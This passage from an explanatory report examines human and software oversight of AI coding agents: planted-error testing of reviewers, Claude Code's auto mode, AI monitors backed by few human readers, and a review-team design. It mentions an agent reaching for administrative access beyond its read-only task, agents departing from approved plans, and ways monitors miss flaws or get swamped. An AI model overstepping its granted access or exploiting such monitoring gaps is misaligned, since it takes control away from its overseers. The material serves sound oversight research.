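The warning may have a more lasting benefit. After Vicente and Matute switched the AI off in the third experiment, people who had used it without a warning still repeated its mistakes more often than people who had never used it (24% versus 6%). The rate among people who had received the warning was 15%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups' rates.

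### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Planted errors can measure how many mistakes reviewers miss. They may also help reviewers find real mistakes, because people, including radiologists and airport screeners, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) asked students to search screens of letters for a rare T or O. One experiment with 32 students mixed in 50 extra screens that always contained a target and showed the students afterwards where it was. Students then found 75.6% of the real targets, up from 68.0%, without raising more false alarms.

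The benefit was narrow. In an earlier experiment, students who saw only one of the two letters on the extra screens got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking suggested why, since students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often, and the extra screens didn't make them inspect more of the display. A code reviewer who keeps finding planted database deletions may likewise learn to look for deletions and still miss code that leaves refunds out of a bill.

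It is also unclear how many errors a team would have to plant. The extra screens doubled the share of screens containing a target, from 20% to 40%. If 30 of every 1,000 AI outputs are flawed, a team could double the share of flawed outputs by planting 32 more, but would have to plant more than 600 to reach 40%. Becker and colleagues found that the students' impression of how common targets were seemed to matter more than the feedback, so planting only a few errors might do little.

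Other attempts to help people find rare targets have had little success. Becker and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people did no better when they were shown which parts of the screen they hadn't looked at, or when they were made to wait before answering. Having a second person search helped in one study but not in another.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that many airports already plant targets by projecting pictures of fake weapons onto X-ray images of real bags. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get. In the United States, screeners whose monthly scores fall too low must attend remedial training.

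*EduPanel* (2026) applied the method to people checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. They also changed their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%). This suggests that a reviewer can notice a problem and still not act on it, which a test that counts only objections would miss.

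Reviewers may reasonably object to being tested. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe such monitoring as workplace surveillance and warn that managers could reuse the results in performance reviews. They also warn that a measure can stop working once people aim for it. For example, a reviewer whose pay depends on catching planted errors has a reason to learn what they look like.

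### Breaks, rotation and rewards

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend enforced breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. A reviewer who misses a planted error could be given a break or retraining. These are sensible proposals drawn from other fields, but the paper doesn't test them on people reviewing AI agents.

The benefit of breaks is also limited, because even early in a session, Anthropic's paid testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

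There is better evidence for rewards and feedback, which made people with AI help more accurate in the reasoning puzzles, as small payments did in the film quiz. But in both experiments, the researchers could score answers immediately. An employer usually doesn't know which outputs are flawed, so it can pay reviewers for catching planted errors but not for catching most real ones. It would also have to penalise false alarms, because otherwise reviewers could earn the most by rejecting everything.

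Removing a bad incentive may be easier than designing a good one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest dropping output targets like those that discouraged Australia's Robodebt staff from checking debt notices. They also suggest using reviewers who gain nothing from approval, unlike a programmer who reviews a coding agent's work and benefits from approving it.

### Giving the routine checks to software

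Anthropic chose the second option for Claude Code. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on most of its plans for individuals and teams started in auto mode, in which software examines each action and is meant to block those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

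When the software blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. In one case inside the company, an agent assigned to set up read-only access to billing records tried to use a role with full administrative control. The software detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

The realistic alternative to auto mode was often no check. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission prompts turned off. Auto mode also disables users' broadest standing permissions, such as letting the agent run any Python program, so for some users it is stricter than what they had before.

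If the agent makes no progress after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This is a reasonable precaution, but it recreates one of Bainbridge's ironies. The user takes over after the agent has repeatedly tried things that look dangerous, and she may not have been following what it was doing.

Other fields are considering similar changes. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the scholar Price to test medical AI with minimal help from clinicians, then have experts audit random samples once it is in use. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to notice that a system is failing, because they can track its results across many patients.

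### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic's evidence from real work comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The company included only sessions from users who had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how harmful the agent's actions were and on how explicitly the user had asked for them. A harm score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

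Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% for auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested.

The comparison is useful because it covers real projects, where users had something to lose. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged all the harmful ones. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the harmful share would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because they flagged minor problems more readily there, the share would be 2.4%. The modes would look very different despite being equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

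Users also chose their own mode. Someone changing a live database may have kept manual approval because the work was risky, which would make manual approval look worse than it was. But auto-mode sessions may have been longer, giving the agent more chances to do damage, which would make auto mode look worse than it was. Only randomly assigning users to modes would settle the comparison.

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. Mistakes do the most harm there, so the effort of human review is easiest to justify. But to follow this advice, a user must recognise a high-stakes change and review it well. Someone who has let software approve everything else for months may be out of practice at both.

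### Whether people will trust the checker too much

A reviewer who relaxed because the agent was usually right could relax further because software has checked its work. Let *a* be the share of flaws she catches when nobody else checks, *s* the share the software catches, and *b* the share of the remaining flaws that she catches once the software is in place. The software reduces the number of missed flaws if

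(1 − *s*) × (1 − *b*) < 1 − *a*

Suppose a reviewer used to catch half of all flaws but, now that software checks first, catches only a tenth of those it misses. The software must catch more than 44% of flaws for fewer to get through than before. If it catches 60%, 36 of every 100 flaws get through instead of 50. If it catches 30%, 63 get through.

The case for moving the check from people to software is easy to make for permission prompts. The paid testers caught so few dangerous commands that software could miss most of them and still catch more, even if people stopped checking altogether. Keeping the testers' check as well would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The case is much weaker when the human checker is a careful specialist who catches most mistakes.

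*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that when any AI system judges another's work, somebody also has to establish that its judgments are right. It cites medical summaries in which AI invented something in 1.47% of cases and left something out in 3.45%, errors rare enough that a person reading one summary at a time could miss them. It also describes a lawsuit in which citations to non-existent cases got past both the lawyer who filed them and the trial court, which shows that a second check by a person can also fail.

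AI companies already rely heavily on software to check their own agents. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, of which people read about 50. They found no published test of how well the human reviewers who back up such monitors perform. They propose planting flaws across all agent activity and counting how many get past both the software and the people.

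Speed matters as well as accuracy. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but stopping the agent took another two and a half hours. A surge of flags would lengthen such delays. If one incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, reading them all would take almost two years.

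A checker built on the same model as the agent may also miss the problems the agent misses. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI systems on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers and found that different models caught largely different errors. Two checkers that each catch 60% of flaws will together catch 84% if their misses are unrelated, but still only 60% if they miss the same flaws. Finding errors in a paper differs from stopping a dangerous command, but the result is a good reason to try a checker from another developer.

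### Whether the agent follows its plan

Having people check larger decisions often means asking them to approve a plan instead of each command. Users already reject far more plans than permission prompts, so they seem more willing to exercise judgement on plans. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note that developers tend to assume an agent will follow its plan. If it doesn't, the person who approved the plan hasn't approved what the agent did.

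An agent can do damage even when it follows its plan exactly. "Install the project by running its setup script" accurately describes `python3 setup.py`, but the user learns no more about the script's contents from that description than from the command itself.

Software can help detect when an agent departs from its plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions. A company could also compare the plan with the log. If the plan mentions two test files and the log shows a change to the payment settings, the software can stop the agent and ask the user about that one difference. This would catch unexpected actions, but not a bad plan or a harmful script included in the plan.

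### A design for ten reviewers

Suppose a company's coding agents produce 2,000 changes a week, and its ten reviewers each have 30 hours a week for checking them. If they review everything, each change gets nine minutes. The company could instead run a software check on every change and divide the 300 hours like this:

| Work | Hours a week | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Review the 200 riskiest changes, 45 minutes each | 150 | Indirect, from studies of workload |
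| Review 100 of the other changes at random, 30 minutes each | 50 | Mostly arithmetic |
| Review 20 planted errors, 45 minutes each | 15 | Good for measuring misses, limited for reducing them |
| Do some of the work without AI | 40 | Weak, because studies of skill loss conflict |
| Investigate disputed blocks and defects found later | 45 | Untested |

The software check should come from a different developer than the agent. The evidence that software outperforms human checkers is strongest for obviously dangerous commands and weaker for subtle bugs, so the company should test the software with planted errors too.

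The company should choose the 200 riskiest changes by what they can affect, such as customer data, payments or passwords, rather than by how alarming they look. Otherwise a harmful script with a routine name would go unreviewed. The random sample helps catch mistakes in this sorting and shows whether the agents are getting worse. If reviewers catch 60% of the flaws in the sample, a rise in flawed changes from 0.5% to 2% would increase the number of flaws they find in three months from about four to about 16.

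In the random sample, reviewers should record their verdict before seeing the software's, because their first answers are a better measure of whether the software is right than their final ones. In the heart-sound trial, physicians' first answers stayed as accurate as before while the AI failed, but their final answers got worse. The evidence that answering first improves people's final decisions is mixed, so the company could test this on the risky changes. It could require a first answer on half of them, chosen at random, and compare how many planted errors reviewers catch with and without it. Three months of data would reveal only a large difference, of about 17 percentage points.

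Someone outside the team should plant the errors and keep changing their type, because in the letter-search experiments the extra screens did not improve detection of targets that never appeared on them. Each reviewer would see about 26 planted errors in three months. If a reviewer caught 60% of them, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, which is too uncertain to base her pay on. The team's combined rate would be accurate to within about six percentage points. The company can therefore judge the team as a whole and show individual results only to the reviewer concerned, which also limits surveillance.

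Reviewers should change tasks every hour or so to limit fatigue, although nobody has shown how much this would help. Reviewers also need enough power to act on what they find. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a proposal by Davy van de Sande and colleagues that medical reviewers need knowledge of the system, time, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. In this team, rejecting a change should take no more paperwork than approving it, and nobody should have a target for approvals. The support for these rules comes from cases such as Robodebt and the Polish employment service, not from experiments.

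The company should also keep the records that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends. For each change, it would record whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, and which defects were found later, with their severity and how long they took to find. After a year, the company could compare the changes that people reviewed with those of similar risk that only software checked. The risk would have to be similar because reviewers get the most dangerous changes.

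If the agents start producing 4,000 changes a week, about 400 of them will be risky, and reviewing those properly would take all 300 hours. The company would then have to hire more reviewers, slow the agents down or let software decide more of the risky cases. If it did none of these and the reviewers started to hurry, the planted errors would give it some warning.
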